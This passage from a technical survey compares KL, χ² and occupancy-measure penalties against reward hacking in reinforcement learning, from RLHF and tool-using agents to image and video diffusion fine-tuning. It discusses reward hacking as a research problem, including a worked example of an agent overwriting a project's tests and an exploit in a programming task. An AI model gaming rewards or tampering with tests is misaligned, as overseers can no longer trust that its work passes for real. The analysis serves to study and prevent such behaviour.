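The diabetes result is the clearest. None of the 14 coefficients for action KL gave a better median than the reference model, which imitates a standard insulin controller, so the action penalty didn't fail there just because its coefficient was too small. The occupancy penalties came close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

In traffic, the action penalty did almost as well as the occupancy penalty, probably because parking on an on-ramp takes actions that the reference model rarely takes there, so the hack is visible in single actions too. In the pandemic simulator, every method scored far below the −2.65 achieved by training on the true reward. The best result there, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the occupancy of states alone, so χ² isn't always the better choice.

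Liu and colleagues point out that choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. The choice matters a lot, since in the diabetes experiment only three of the seven coefficients for state-action χ² beat the reference model. With the largest coefficient, the true reward fell to −113.3, although such a strong penalty should have kept the policy close to the reference. Errors in estimating or optimizing the penalty probably caused this.

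The RLHF comparison is weaker evidence for χ² than it looks. The trained model beat the starting model in 52% to 54% of comparisons with χ², depending on the seed, and in 12% to 54% with KL, because one KL run ended in reward hacking. But Laidlaw and colleagues put the $k_3$ estimate in the loss, which gives the gradient of the opposite KL to the one in the usual RLHF objective. The gradient of their χ² loss is that same gradient plus half the gradient of χ². The experiment shows the benefit of adding χ² to the opposite KL, and doesn't test χ² against the usual KL.

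### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

A developer can calculate action divergences directly, because both models assign a probability to every action. An occupancy measure also depends on how the environment responds over many steps, so it usually has no formula. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization), estimates the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference model's. Once the discriminator is fully trained, its output $d(s,a)$ equals $\ln(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

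In each round, ORPO collects trajectories from both models and trains the discriminator on them. It averages $e^d - 1$ over the policy's visits to estimate χ², then subtracts $\lambda e^{d}/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward at each step, where λ is the penalty coefficient. Finally, it updates the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

The exponential magnifies any error in $d$, so ORPO caps the penalty at each step and drops the top and bottom 1% of values when it estimates χ². Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training. The cap can reduce the penalty in the states where χ² should be largest, although raising or lowering it tenfold made little difference to the results.

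The discriminator can also learn too little. Laidlaw and colleagues found that its output matched the exact ratio well in the diabetes environment, but Liu and colleagues found that in the traffic environment its loss stayed near its starting value of 1.4. This is about 2 ln 2, the loss of a discriminator that outputs zero everywhere and so gives every state the same penalty. The loss alone doesn't show that the discriminator failed to learn, because a perfect discriminator would also have a loss of about 1.4 if the two models behaved identically.

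Liu and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. When they trained the discriminator longer, ORPO spent much less time on states and actions that the reference model never visits. In their own method, which optimizes the worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation, longer training brought the traffic loss below 0.2. Longer training helped little in the diabetes and pandemic simulators. They found no states there that the reference model hadn't visited, but they warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events, and they call such events an open problem.

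### When no coefficient favours the good policy

Even an exact occupancy penalty can fail if hacking earns enough reward. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this with three fixed policies in four small grid worlds. They trained a cautious policy in a version of each world without the exploit and used it as the reference. They trained a hacking policy on the proxy reward and a good policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any coefficient λ would rank the good policy first when each policy's score was its proxy reward minus λ times its occupancy divergence from the reference.

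Write $J$ for a policy's proxy reward and $D$ for its divergence from the cautious policy, with subscripts $C$, $H$ and $G$ for the cautious, hacking and good policies. The usual case requires

$$\frac{J_H - J_G}{D_H - D_G} < \lambda < \frac{J_G - J_C}{D_G}$$

Suppose the cautious policy earns 10 at a divergence of 0, the good one earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking one earns 30 at a divergence of 6. The good policy scores higher than the hacking one only if the penalty coefficient λ is above 4, and higher than the cautious one only if λ is below 2, so no coefficient makes the good policy the best of the three.

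The results depended on how they turned the learned values into a random policy. One version, soft-Q, favours actions with higher values, and the other takes a random action 5% of the time. These are the shares of ten seeds for which some coefficient worked:

| Policy | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-Q | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
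| Soft-Q | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

This test didn't train any policy with the penalty, and training might find a fourth policy that improves on the cautious one without hacking, so a 0% result doesn't prove that ORPO would fail. Laidlaw and colleagues did train with the penalty in their tomato grid, and state-action χ² raised the true reward from 5.86 to 9.17. Their reference model had learned from the true reward and then took random actions 10% of the time, so it already visited most of the states that a good policy needs. Opryshko and colleagues' cautious policies had less relevant experience, because they learned in versions of the environment that lacked part of the final one. An occupancy penalty probably works best when the reference model already shows the desired behaviour some of the time.

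Opryshko and colleagues' own method needs no reference policy. It predicts how learning from each new experience would change the agent, and discards the experience if that change would lower its current estimate of the reward. In all four grids it performed about as well as the policy trained on the true reward, but it needs initial data without any hacking.

### From chat to agents that use tools

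In single-turn chat, the two penalties coincide. If a whole response counts as one action, the prompt is the only state, and the policy does not affect it. If each token counts as an action, the state is the text so far, which contains every earlier action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the token KLs. The two penalties can differ in the blood sugar example because many series of doses can lead to the same reading.

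They expected the penalties to differ once developers trained language models over many turns or with tools. Whether this happens depends on what counts as the state. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) both exclude tool outputs, as does the database agent described earlier. This leaves out no divergence, because after the same transcript a tool's reply has the same probability whichever model made the call, so its log ratio is zero. If the state is the complete transcript, the occupancy KL still equals the discounted total, even when tools respond at random. The two differ when the state omits some of the history, as when it is only the files on a disk, the contents of a database, or a context window that has dropped its oldest turns.

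Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, and the reference model has a 0.1% chance of overwriting the project's tests on each call. Training raises this to 1% and changes nothing else. The chance that the tests are overwritten by the end rises from 18% to 87%, a divergence of 1.11 nats in the state of the files. The action divergences add up to 1.22 nats, so a penalty on the total already covers this change, but their average is only 0.006 nats per call.

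There is little direct evidence on such agents. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures exploits in multi-step tool tasks, including chained ones, and compares related models to study the effect of reinforcement learning. It evaluates making the environment harder to exploit as a defence, but does not compare action and occupancy penalties on these tasks.

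## What does noise do to a penalty in image and video models?

Most penalties for image and video models compare the policy with the reference at noisy states. Adding the same noise to two distributions shrinks the KL divergence between them, and differences in fine detail shrink fastest. If a developer compares only noisy states, a reward that favours a certain texture can change every finished image and add almost nothing to the penalty.

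### How fast the divergence shrinks

Many current models mix the finished sample $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ in a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\varepsilon$$

At $t=0$ the state is the clean sample, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. Generation runs from $t=1$ down to 0.

Consider one pattern whose strength varies from image to image. Under the reference model its strength has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $s$, and training shifts the average by $m$ without changing the spread. On clean samples the divergence is $m^2/2s^2$. In the noised state the shift is $(1-t)m$ and the variance is $(1-t)^2s^2+t^2$, so

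$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{(1-t)^2m^2}{2\big[(1-t)^2s^2+t^2\big]}$$

Suppose the coarse pattern is the brightness of the sky, with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of 3, and the fine pattern is film grain, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a shift of 0.3. Both have shifted by three standard deviations, so each has a divergence of 4.5 nats before noise is added.

| Noise level $t$ | Fine pattern (nats) | Coarse pattern (nats) |
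|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.01 | 4.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 4.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.26 |

The fine pattern has lost half its divergence by $t=0.09$, while the coarse one loses half only by $t=0.5$. Divergence caused by a loss of variety shrinks even faster. If training keeps each pattern's mean but cuts its standard deviation to a tenth, both patterns have a divergence of 1.81 nats before noise is added. At $t=0.5$, the divergence is 0.094 nats for the coarse pattern and 0.000024 for the fine one.

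*Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (2012) shows that, in general, the KL between two distributions falls at a rate of half their Fisher divergence as the variance of the added Gaussian noise grows. The Fisher divergence is the average squared difference between the two distributions' scores, and a score is the gradient of a log density. When the noise variance is near zero, the KL falls by 450 nats per unit of variance for the film grain and 4.5 for the sky. *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) shows that only the random part of noising lowers the KL. Moving both distributions in the same way, such as scaling them by $1-t$, leaves it unchanged.

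Suppose the reward rises in proportion to the pattern's strength, and a penalty on clean samples would allow the shifts above, 0.3 for the grain and 3 for the sky. If the developer instead penalizes only $\mathrm{KL}_{0.5}$ at the same coefficient, the allowed shifts become 30.3 for the grain and 6 for the sky. In practice, the grain would stop growing long before it reached 30.3, but mainly because a real reward would level off, not because of the penalty.

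A larger coefficient helps here, unlike in the barista example, because Gaussian noise never makes two different distributions identical. But no single coefficient suits both patterns, since multiplying β by 101 to bring the grain's shift back to 0.3 would limit the sky's shift to 0.06.

### Three penalties that look alike

The table shows the *noised divergence*, the KL between the two models' distributions of noised states. Estimating it takes some work because neither density has a formula. Most developers instead use a velocity anchor, which penalizes the squared difference between the two networks' velocities at a given noised state. The velocity is the direction between clean sample and noise that the sampler follows.

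Researchers can compare velocities at the states the policy passes through while it generates, which is called an *on-path anchor*. Or they can add fresh noise to a finished sample and compare velocities there, which is called a *re-noised anchor*. The re-noised anchor is convenient because it needs no record of the sampling steps. *FewStepRL* (2026) describes a re-noised anchor for models that generate in a few large steps, using the average velocity over a step instead of the velocity at an instant.

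The velocity difference and the noised divergence are related. Li, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-Based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, show that if each network's velocity is exact for its own noised outputs, then

$$\Delta v = -\frac{t}{1-t}\,\Delta(\text{score})$$

Close to the clean sample, the factor $t/(1-t)$ is tiny. At $t=0.01$, it turns a squared score difference of 1 into a squared velocity difference of about 0.0001. Differences in fine detail appear mostly at low noise, so an anchor needs a large weight there to count them properly.

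### The weight that gives a KL divergence

*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) explains that practitioners replace the endpoint divergence with a sum of divergences over sampling steps. The sum has a simple form when the sampler is stochastic. In a step of length $h$, the sampler moves the state by $h$ times a drift $b$ and adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2h$. From the same state, the policy and the reference produce Gaussians with equal variance whose means differ by $h\,\Delta b$. Their KL is $h\|\Delta b\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

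The chain rule adds these terms along the path. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so the start contributes nothing:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\int_0^1 \frac{\|\Delta b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt$$

*KL Convergence Guarantees for Score diffusion models under minimal data assumptions* (2023) states the continuous-time formula, including a term for different starting distributions.

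To turn drifts into velocities, one needs to know how much noise the sampler adds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, write its variance as $\sigma^2 = 2\eta t/(1-t)$, where η sets the amount. The drift difference is then $(1+\eta)\Delta v$, and substituting gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\int_0^1 \frac{(1+\eta)^2}{4\eta}\cdot\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|\Delta v\|^2\,dt$$

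An on-path anchor with this time weight is therefore the path divergence, which bounds the endpoint KL from above by the data-processing inequality. The factor containing η has its minimum value of 1 at $\eta=1$, the noise level at which the reference sampler exactly reverses the noising process.

The same weight comes out of the shrinkage law. Replacing scores with velocities in the 2012 result shows that, for exact velocities,

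$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \int_t^1 \frac{1-u}{u}\,\mathbb{E}\|\Delta v_u\|^2\,du$$

The anchor thus adds up the divergence that noise removes at each level, and the sum over all levels is the full clean divergence. *Mutual Information Estimation via Score-to-Fisher Bridge for Nonlinear Gaussian Noise Channels* (2025) derives the version with scores. If a developer applies the anchor only above $t=0.5$, it recovers exactly the noised divergence at that level, which is 0.045 of the film grain's 4.5 nats.

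### What other weights measure

For the two Gaussian patterns the integrals have exact answers at $\eta=1$:

| Time weight | Fine pattern | Coarse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| $(1-t)/t$ | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| $1-t$ | 0.53 | 2.25 |
| 1 (constant) | 0.71 | 7.07 |
| $2t$ | 0.36 | 9.64 |

With a constant weight, the anchor equals the true KL multiplied by $\pi s/2$, where $\pi \approx 3.14$. This factor goes to zero as the detail gets finer, so no fixed multiplier can turn the anchor into an upper bound on the true KL. The same holds for any weight that stays finite near the clean sample.

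Integration by parts shows that a velocity anchor with the weight $1-t$ is the plain average of $\mathrm{KL}_t$ over all noise levels. The constant weight and $2t$ also give sums of noised divergences, with more emphasis on high noise. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (2023) similarly interprets diffusion training losses as likelihood bounds on data with added noise. A velocity anchor with a convenient weight can thus miss the same changes as a comparison of noisy states.

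Such weights are common. Passaro and colleagues list $2t$ for RAM, a method that trains on re-noised samples. RAM applies the same weight to its reward term. A network that could set its velocity separately at every noise level would reach the same solution under any weight the two terms share. So the $2t$ distorts how the anchor measures KL, but it needn't distort the trade-off with reward as badly.

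The weight $(1-t)/t$ grows without limit as $t$ goes to 0, which gives developers a practical reason to avoid it. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping every weighted term bounded across noise levels and rule this weight out. In the Gaussian example, the growth is harmless because the velocity difference shrinks along with $t$. A trained network's errors may not shrink, in which case the integral can diverge.

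Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, proved that the KL weight gives an upper bound on the endpoint divergence and that other weights in general do not. They also found that this weight made their training loss very noisy. They cut the variance of the loss from 98.48 to 0.068 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by sampling the heavily weighted noise levels more often and scaling down each sample's contribution to the loss to compensate.

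Their results also give some support to weights that discount fine detail. For one model on CIFAR-10, the KL weight with this sampling improved the negative log-likelihood from 3.16 to 2.95 bits per dimension but worsened FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, from 3.98 to 6.03. Song and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the pictures. KL includes detail that people barely notice, so leaving some of it out can be reasonable if it doesn't affect the reward either. This reasoning doesn't apply to a reward model that responds to grain.

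### Why re-noised samples can miss a collapse

Song and colleagues' bound also applies to finished samples with noise added back, but it requires the true velocity of the policy's noised outputs. A re-noised anchor instead uses the velocity the policy's network predicts, which can differ from the true velocity after reward training. When it does, even the right time weight doesn't guarantee a bound.

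Suppose half of the reference model's portraits face left and half face right. At low noise, the two groups of noised states hardly overlap. If the policy copies the reference except at low-noise states on the left-facing side, where it steers the image to the right-facing side, every finished portrait faces right. The divergence of the policy's finished portraits from the reference's is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

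If we add a little noise back to those portraits, they land among right-facing states, where the two networks agree. At high noise, the networks agree everywhere. The re-noised anchor is therefore close to zero for any time weight, so increasing β has almost no effect. An on-path anchor detects the change because half of the policy's paths still pass through the left-facing states.

During training, the re-noised anchor would oppose the change as long as some finished portraits faced left. Once none did, it would no longer pull the policy back. Whether real training reaches that point is an empirical question, but a low value of the re-noised anchor can't rule it out. *FewStepRL* also computes the anchor as a plain average of squared differences, without the KL weight.

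### Samplers without noise

As η goes to 0, the factor $(1+\eta)^2/4\eta$ goes to infinity. Many image models generate without noise. Two noise-free samplers that start from the same point but use different velocities are certain to follow different paths, so their path divergence is infinite, even though their endpoint divergence may be finite.

A finite velocity anchor on such a sampler limits how far samples move, but does not by itself limit the KL. In a toy example, the reference flow starts with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and leaves them unchanged. The policy moves each value towards the nearest multiple of 0.002 until the values fill only a tenth of the range. No value moves by more than 0.0009, and the unweighted anchor is below one millionth. But the density is ten times higher wherever values remain, so the KL is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

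*Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the KL that contains the squared velocity error, a term that depends on the reference's scores, and a term for how strongly the changed velocities squeeze nearby points together or spread them apart. The paper trains on the velocity error alone, without the other two terms, because it takes less computation. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) also notes that training for likelihood under a noise-free sampler requires higher-order information about the scores.

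The gap may be small for well-trained networks. Song and colleagues did not prove that their bound holds for noise-free sampling, but it held in all their experiments. However, those networks had learned to match data, and a reward can push a network towards velocities that no longer fit its own outputs.

### When the steps change but the images don't

A path penalty can also be far larger than the change in the outputs warrants, as Passaro and colleagues point out. For example, suppose a sampler takes ten random steps, each with a standard deviation of 1, and outputs their sum. A policy that adds 0.5 to every step has a path divergence of 1.25 nats and an endpoint divergence of the same size. A policy that adds 0.5 to the first five steps and subtracts 0.5 from the last five has the same path divergence, but the shifts cancel, so its outputs have exactly the reference distribution.

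Later noise can also reduce the effect of an early change. *The Effect of Stochasticity in Score-Based Diffusion Sampling* (2025) shows that when two distributions go through the same sampling steps, the KL between them falls if the steps add noise and stays constant if they don't. Suppose the policy shifts the sky pattern by one standard deviation at $t=0.9$, which produces a KL of 0.5 nats, and follows the reference from there. With $\eta=1$, the KL for the finished images is only 0.006 nats, while the path penalty still includes at least 0.5 nats.

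The path divergence also depends on the sampler's noise level, η. Each exact model produces the same finished distribution at any η, so the endpoint divergence for the sky pattern is always 4.5 nats. The path divergence is 4.5 nats at $\eta=1$, 13.6 at $\eta=0.1$ and 115 at $\eta=0.01$. Reducing the sampler's noise without changing β therefore makes the penalty much stricter on these models.

### When the starting noise decides the result

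*Adjoint Matching* gives an exact formula for the bias that arises, as described earlier, when the policy can't change its starting noise. Writing $z$ for the starting noise and $x$ for the finished sample, the best policy under a path penalty is

$$\pi^*(z,x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z,x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z(z)}, \qquad Z(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta} \,\big|\, z\big]$$

A starting point $z$ that tends to give high rewards has a large $Z(z)$, and dividing by $Z(z)$ cancels that advantage. If $x$ doesn't depend on $z$, $Z$ is a constant and the finished samples follow the intended distribution.

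For a Gaussian distribution and a linear reward, the bias means that the policy achieves only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the intended shift, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the starting point and the finished sample. At a correlation of 0.9, it achieves 19% of the shift. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) notes that the bias is largest when the starting point and the sample are strongly coupled, as in flow matching with a noise-free sampler.

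The memoryless schedule, which removes this coupling, is $\eta=1$ in the notation used here. DDPM, the original diffusion sampler, already uses this much noise. The later DDIM sampler and flow matching commonly use none, so developers have to add noise for fine-tuning. They could instead train another model to choose better starting noise, but *Adjoint Matching* argues that this only moves the work to that model.

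Less noise can also make the result independent of the starting point. By *Adjoint Matching*'s criterion, any constant η above zero is enough in theory, because the variance is still infinite at $t=1$. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) uses such a scaled-down schedule. But only $\eta=1$ lets developers switch to another sampler afterwards. At $\eta=0.1$, the smallest path divergence that shifts the sky pattern by 3 is 4.5 nats, while exact velocities would need 13.6. Training therefore favours velocities that give the right images only with that sampler.

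According to *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026), implementations have to clip the noise schedule near the start, and very large early noise can weaken the reward signal. Clipping has little effect at full noise strength ($\eta=1$). If the sampler adds no noise until $t$ has fallen to 0.95, the sky pattern keeps a correlation of only 0.05 with its starting value, and the policy still achieves 99.7% of the intended shift. At $\eta=0.1$, the correlation is 0.74 and the policy achieves 45% of the shift, compared with 65% for the film grain, so this bias also reduces the shift in layout more than in texture.

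## What happened when image and video models were trained under such penalties?

In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained video models whose measured KL divergence levelled off while noise textures spread through the videos. In other experiments, a stronger penalty sometimes kept images good and sometimes made them worse.

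Raising the penalty's coefficient helps to tell the causes apart. If the damage shrinks, the old coefficient was too small. If the damage persists while the divergence stays low, the penalty probably doesn't measure it. If the images start to show the reference model's faults, the reference is poor.

### A stable divergence and spoiled videos

Ye and colleagues tested two existing methods, FlowGRPO and DanceGRPO, on Nvidia's video model Cosmos2.5, in versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. FlowGRPO applies GRPO to the denoising steps and penalizes the KL divergence at each step. DanceGRPO has no KL penalty and instead starts all samples for a prompt from the same noise. The two rewards were VideoAlign, which averages learned scores for visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, and VBench, which averages five automatic measures such as smoothness and consistency.

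After 256 training iterations, both methods had raised the reward, but voters who didn't know which video was which preferred the base model's videos. DanceGRPO's were garish and stylized, and FlowGRPO's were blurred and jittery. Only FlowGRPO's failure is relevant to the penalty, and it occurred across the whole range of coefficients Ye and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. At 0.1, the divergence stabilized about midway through training, yet later checkpoints still produced unrealistic noise textures.

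Their explanation is that the penalty compares the policy with the reference network in the wrong places, at the noised states that the policy visits. As the reward changes the policy, those states become unlike anything in the reference network's training. The reference network's predictions there may be arbitrary, in which case matching them doesn't make a video realistic.

No weighting can make a network accurate on states it never learned. Weighting does help with the loss of detail under noise, where both networks can be accurate and a heavier weight on low-noise states recovers the hidden difference.

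The explanation is plausible, but the experiment leaves others open. In theory, a badly trained reference doesn't invalidate the path divergence. The reference distribution is whatever the reference network generates, and the path divergence still limits how far the policy's videos can be from it under the same sampler. Ye and colleagues add that small divergences at each step can build up into a large shift, but the sum over steps already includes that build-up. (An average over steps would not.)

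A constant divergence also doesn't mean that the videos have stopped changing. In the earlier example, a shift in sky brightness and a shift in film grain each came to 4.5 nats, so a policy could exchange one for the other without changing the total. Blurring might also contribute, since noise texture is fine detail. Ye and colleagues say they calculate each step's divergence from the squared difference between the networks' noise predictions. If their code left out the weight that converts this squared difference into a KL divergence, the penalty would undercount texture.

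The reward may not have caused the textures. In a shorter run at β = 0.01, FlowGRPO left the smaller model's VideoAlign reward for text prompts unchanged at 0.408. If the reward was equally flat at β = 0.1, the textures came from drift in training, not from reward hacking. The β = 0.1 run is still the best evidence in these experiments of a penalty failing to detect damage, but it doesn't establish why the damage occurred.

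### The same loss on different samples

As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), which uses the ordinary diffusion loss as its penalty. DDRL takes a video from a dataset, or one that the reference model generated earlier, adds noise, and trains the policy to predict that noise. This loss also uses noised states, but they come from good videos rather than the policy's own. With the right time weights, the loss equals, up to a constant, the KL in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, between whole noising paths.

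Using noised data instead of the policy's re-noised outputs matters in the portrait example, where the policy turns every portrait to the right. Re-noising its outputs hides this change, but the noised data still include left-facing portraits, and the policy's errors on those raise the loss.

The opposite KL is weaker against a fault that affects only some videos. Suppose a share $q$ of the policy's videos have a texture the reference never produces, while the others keep their reference proportions. The opposite KL is then $-\ln(1-q)$, which is only 0.11 nats when $q$ is 10% but 4.6 nats when $q$ is 99%.

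Ye and colleagues correct for this in theory by transforming the reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[-e^{-(r-c)/\beta}\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi), \qquad c = \beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r-c)/\beta}$, the same optimum as under the usual KL penalty. However, the algorithm used in the experiments replaces the exponential with the normalized reward and drops the time weights for stability. Normalization aside, the first change brings back the optimum for the opposite KL, under which the exploit in the programming task rose to 27% of outputs instead of 2%. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments, and the case for DDRL depends on the experimental results.

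### What the voters preferred

For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues stopped every method after 128 iterations because the two rival methods had deteriorated in longer runs. They also averaged the model's weights over training and lowered the learning rate for the larger model. Fifteen people cast about 9,600 votes on pairs of videos without knowing which model had made each video. Half of the voters had co-written the paper. The table gives DDRL's lead in percentage points, which is its share of wins minus its opponent's.

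| Model and reward | Prompt | Lead over base model | Lead over DanceGRPO | Lead over FlowGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, VideoAlign | Text | 22.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 2B, VideoAlign | Image | 4.2 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| 2B, VBench | Text | 8.9 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| 2B, VBench | Image | 15.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 14B, VideoAlign | Text | 8.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 14B, VideoAlign | Image | 12.5 | 5.9 | 11.6 |
| 14B, VBench | Text | 4.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
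| 14B, VBench | Image | 4.5 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

DDRL led in all 24 comparisons. If the votes were spread evenly, each comparison had about 400 votes and a standard error of up to 5 points. Many of the individual leads could therefore be due to chance, and their consistent direction is the stronger evidence.

In five of the eight settings, the base model lost to DDRL by more than either FlowGRPO or DanceGRPO did. These runs lasted 128 iterations, so the result is consistent with voters preferring the base model to the 256-iteration runs. But it gives no reason to think that either method was already worse than the base model after 128 iterations.

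With the smaller model and text prompts, DanceGRPO had the highest VideoAlign reward, 0.715 against DDRL's 0.604. It achieved this by raising the visual and motion scores, but its prompt-matching score fell from 1.69 to 1.50, while DDRL raised all three. Training DDRL for 256 iterations increased its reward to 0.627, and further votes showed no loss of quality.

The video data are a confound because they came from the high-quality collection that Nvidia had used to fine-tune the base model, so DDRL received extra supervised training that the other methods lacked. An image experiment avoids this problem by using pictures that the base model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, had generated. The reward was the accuracy of the text in the image. At similar accuracy scores, between 0.82 and 0.85, voters preferred DDRL to FlowGRPO by 22.1 points and to DanceGRPO by 53.0. This is better evidence for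 anchoring on data, but DDRL changes both the direction of the KL and the samples, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### A penalty on the finished images

Passaro and colleagues keep the velocity anchor and add a penalty on finished images, in a method they call distributional functional rewards (DFR). A distance between two distributions belongs to a whole set of images, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. They obtain it by working out how fast the distance would change if the policy produced a given image slightly more often. For a distance $R$ with coefficient λ, the reward becomes

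$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}(x) = r(x) - \lambda\,\frac{\delta R}{\delta \pi}(x)$$

The second term is a fixed number for each image, so the software never has to differentiate through the distance itself.

Their main distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which they compute on the image model's own latents, the compressed arrays it denoises. Its score for an image is

$$r_{\mathrm{MMD}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}[\rho(x, x')] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\rho(x, y)]$$

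where ρ is the Euclidean distance raised to the power 1.75. An image gains by being far from the policy's other images and loses by being far from the reference model's.

In the portrait example, suppose the distance between left-facing and right-facing portraits is 1. The reference model produces half of each, and the policy has moved to 90% right-facing. A right-facing portrait scores 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and a left-facing one scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the penalty pushes the policy back towards an even split. Once every portrait faces right, the MMD still measures the collapse, but there are no left-facing samples to reward. All the samples then get the same score, which becomes zero when the group average is subtracted, so the penalty has to act before the collapse is complete.

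The second distance, the Fréchet distance, compares the means and covariances of features from three pretrained image encoders. The third uses DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements, to reward an image for differing from the others made for the same prompt. It has no term that pulls the trained model towards the reference model.

A divergence measured on finished images can still be insensitive to fine detail. The shifts in film grain and sky brightness each had a KL of 4.5 nats, but the MMD is about 0.09 for the grain and about 6 for the brightness. MMD depends on the size of a change, not on how unusual the change would be for the reference model, so a texture like the one in FlowGRPO's videos might add little to it.

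Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on text rendering and GenEval, which checks whether an image has the requested objects, colours, counts and positions. The baseline was RAM, which uses only the velocity anchor. Because reward hacking gets worse as training continues, they compared models at the first checkpoint to reach a given reward, with three seeds each. They generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts. Drift was measured as the Fréchet distance from the reference model's images for the same prompt, using two encoders, Inception and DINOv2, and diversity as the average DreamSim distance between images for one prompt.

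| Task, at reward 0.96 | Penalty | Drift (Inception) | Drift (DINOv2) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Anchor only, β = 2 | 119.9 | 1,066 | 0.174 |
| GenEval | With MMD, β = 2 | 110.8 | 992 | 0.196 |
| GenEval | With Fréchet, β = 2 | 112.0 | 994 | 0.193 |
| GenEval | With DreamSim, β = 2 | 114.5 | 1,052 | 0.225 |
| Text rendering | Anchor only, β = 5 | 136.8 | 662 | 0.192 |
| Text rendering | With MMD, β = 4 | 124.9 | 597 | 0.197 |
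| Text rendering | With Fréchet, β = 4 | 121.5 | 585 | 0.213 |
| Text rendering | With DreamSim, β = 5 | 136.1 | 653 | 0.224 |

The paper's headline gains come from different distances. The DreamSim penalty increased diversity by up to 29%, and the Fréchet penalty reduced drift by up to 12%. The untrained model's diversity on the GenEval prompts is 0.302, so the DreamSim penalty recovered about 40% of the diversity lost when training with the anchor alone. The extra penalties made each training step 3% to 9% longer.

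The evaluation measures overlap with the distances used in training. The Fréchet version uses one set of encoders in training, and the drift measure is the same kind of distance computed with other encoders. The DreamSim version uses one of DreamSim's two networks in training, and the table reports diversity measured with the other. Passaro and colleagues exclude from their win counts any result whose encoder is closely related to one used in training, such as DINOv2 drift for the DreamSim version.

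That precaution was needed, because on the text-rendering prompts the DreamSim version's diversity was higher than the untrained model's on the network it trained on (0.355 against 0.307) but lower on the held-out network (0.224 against 0.258). The MMD version gives the cleanest evidence because it uses no encoder. On GenEval, its Inception drift was 8% lower and its diversity 13% higher. On text rendering, its drift was 9% lower, and the difference in diversity was within the variation between seeds. All of these measures are automatic, and no people voted on the images.

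The runs with the anchor alone also show the effects of a weak coefficient. On text rendering, raising β from 2 to 5 cut Inception drift from 219 to 137 and raised diversity from 0.128 to 0.192 at the same reward. The anchor was sensitive to the damage, and giving it more weight helped. But at β = 6 not every seed reached the target reward, and on GenEval at β = 4 every run peaked early and then declined. By that point the anchor was probably limiting useful changes as well as the loss of variety. DFR did better there, though it also had a second coefficient to tune.

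### Where the ordinary penalty worked

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that the KL penalty prevents reward hacking but slows learning. Their results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval support this. HPSv3 in the table is a learned model of human preference that they did not use in training.

| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
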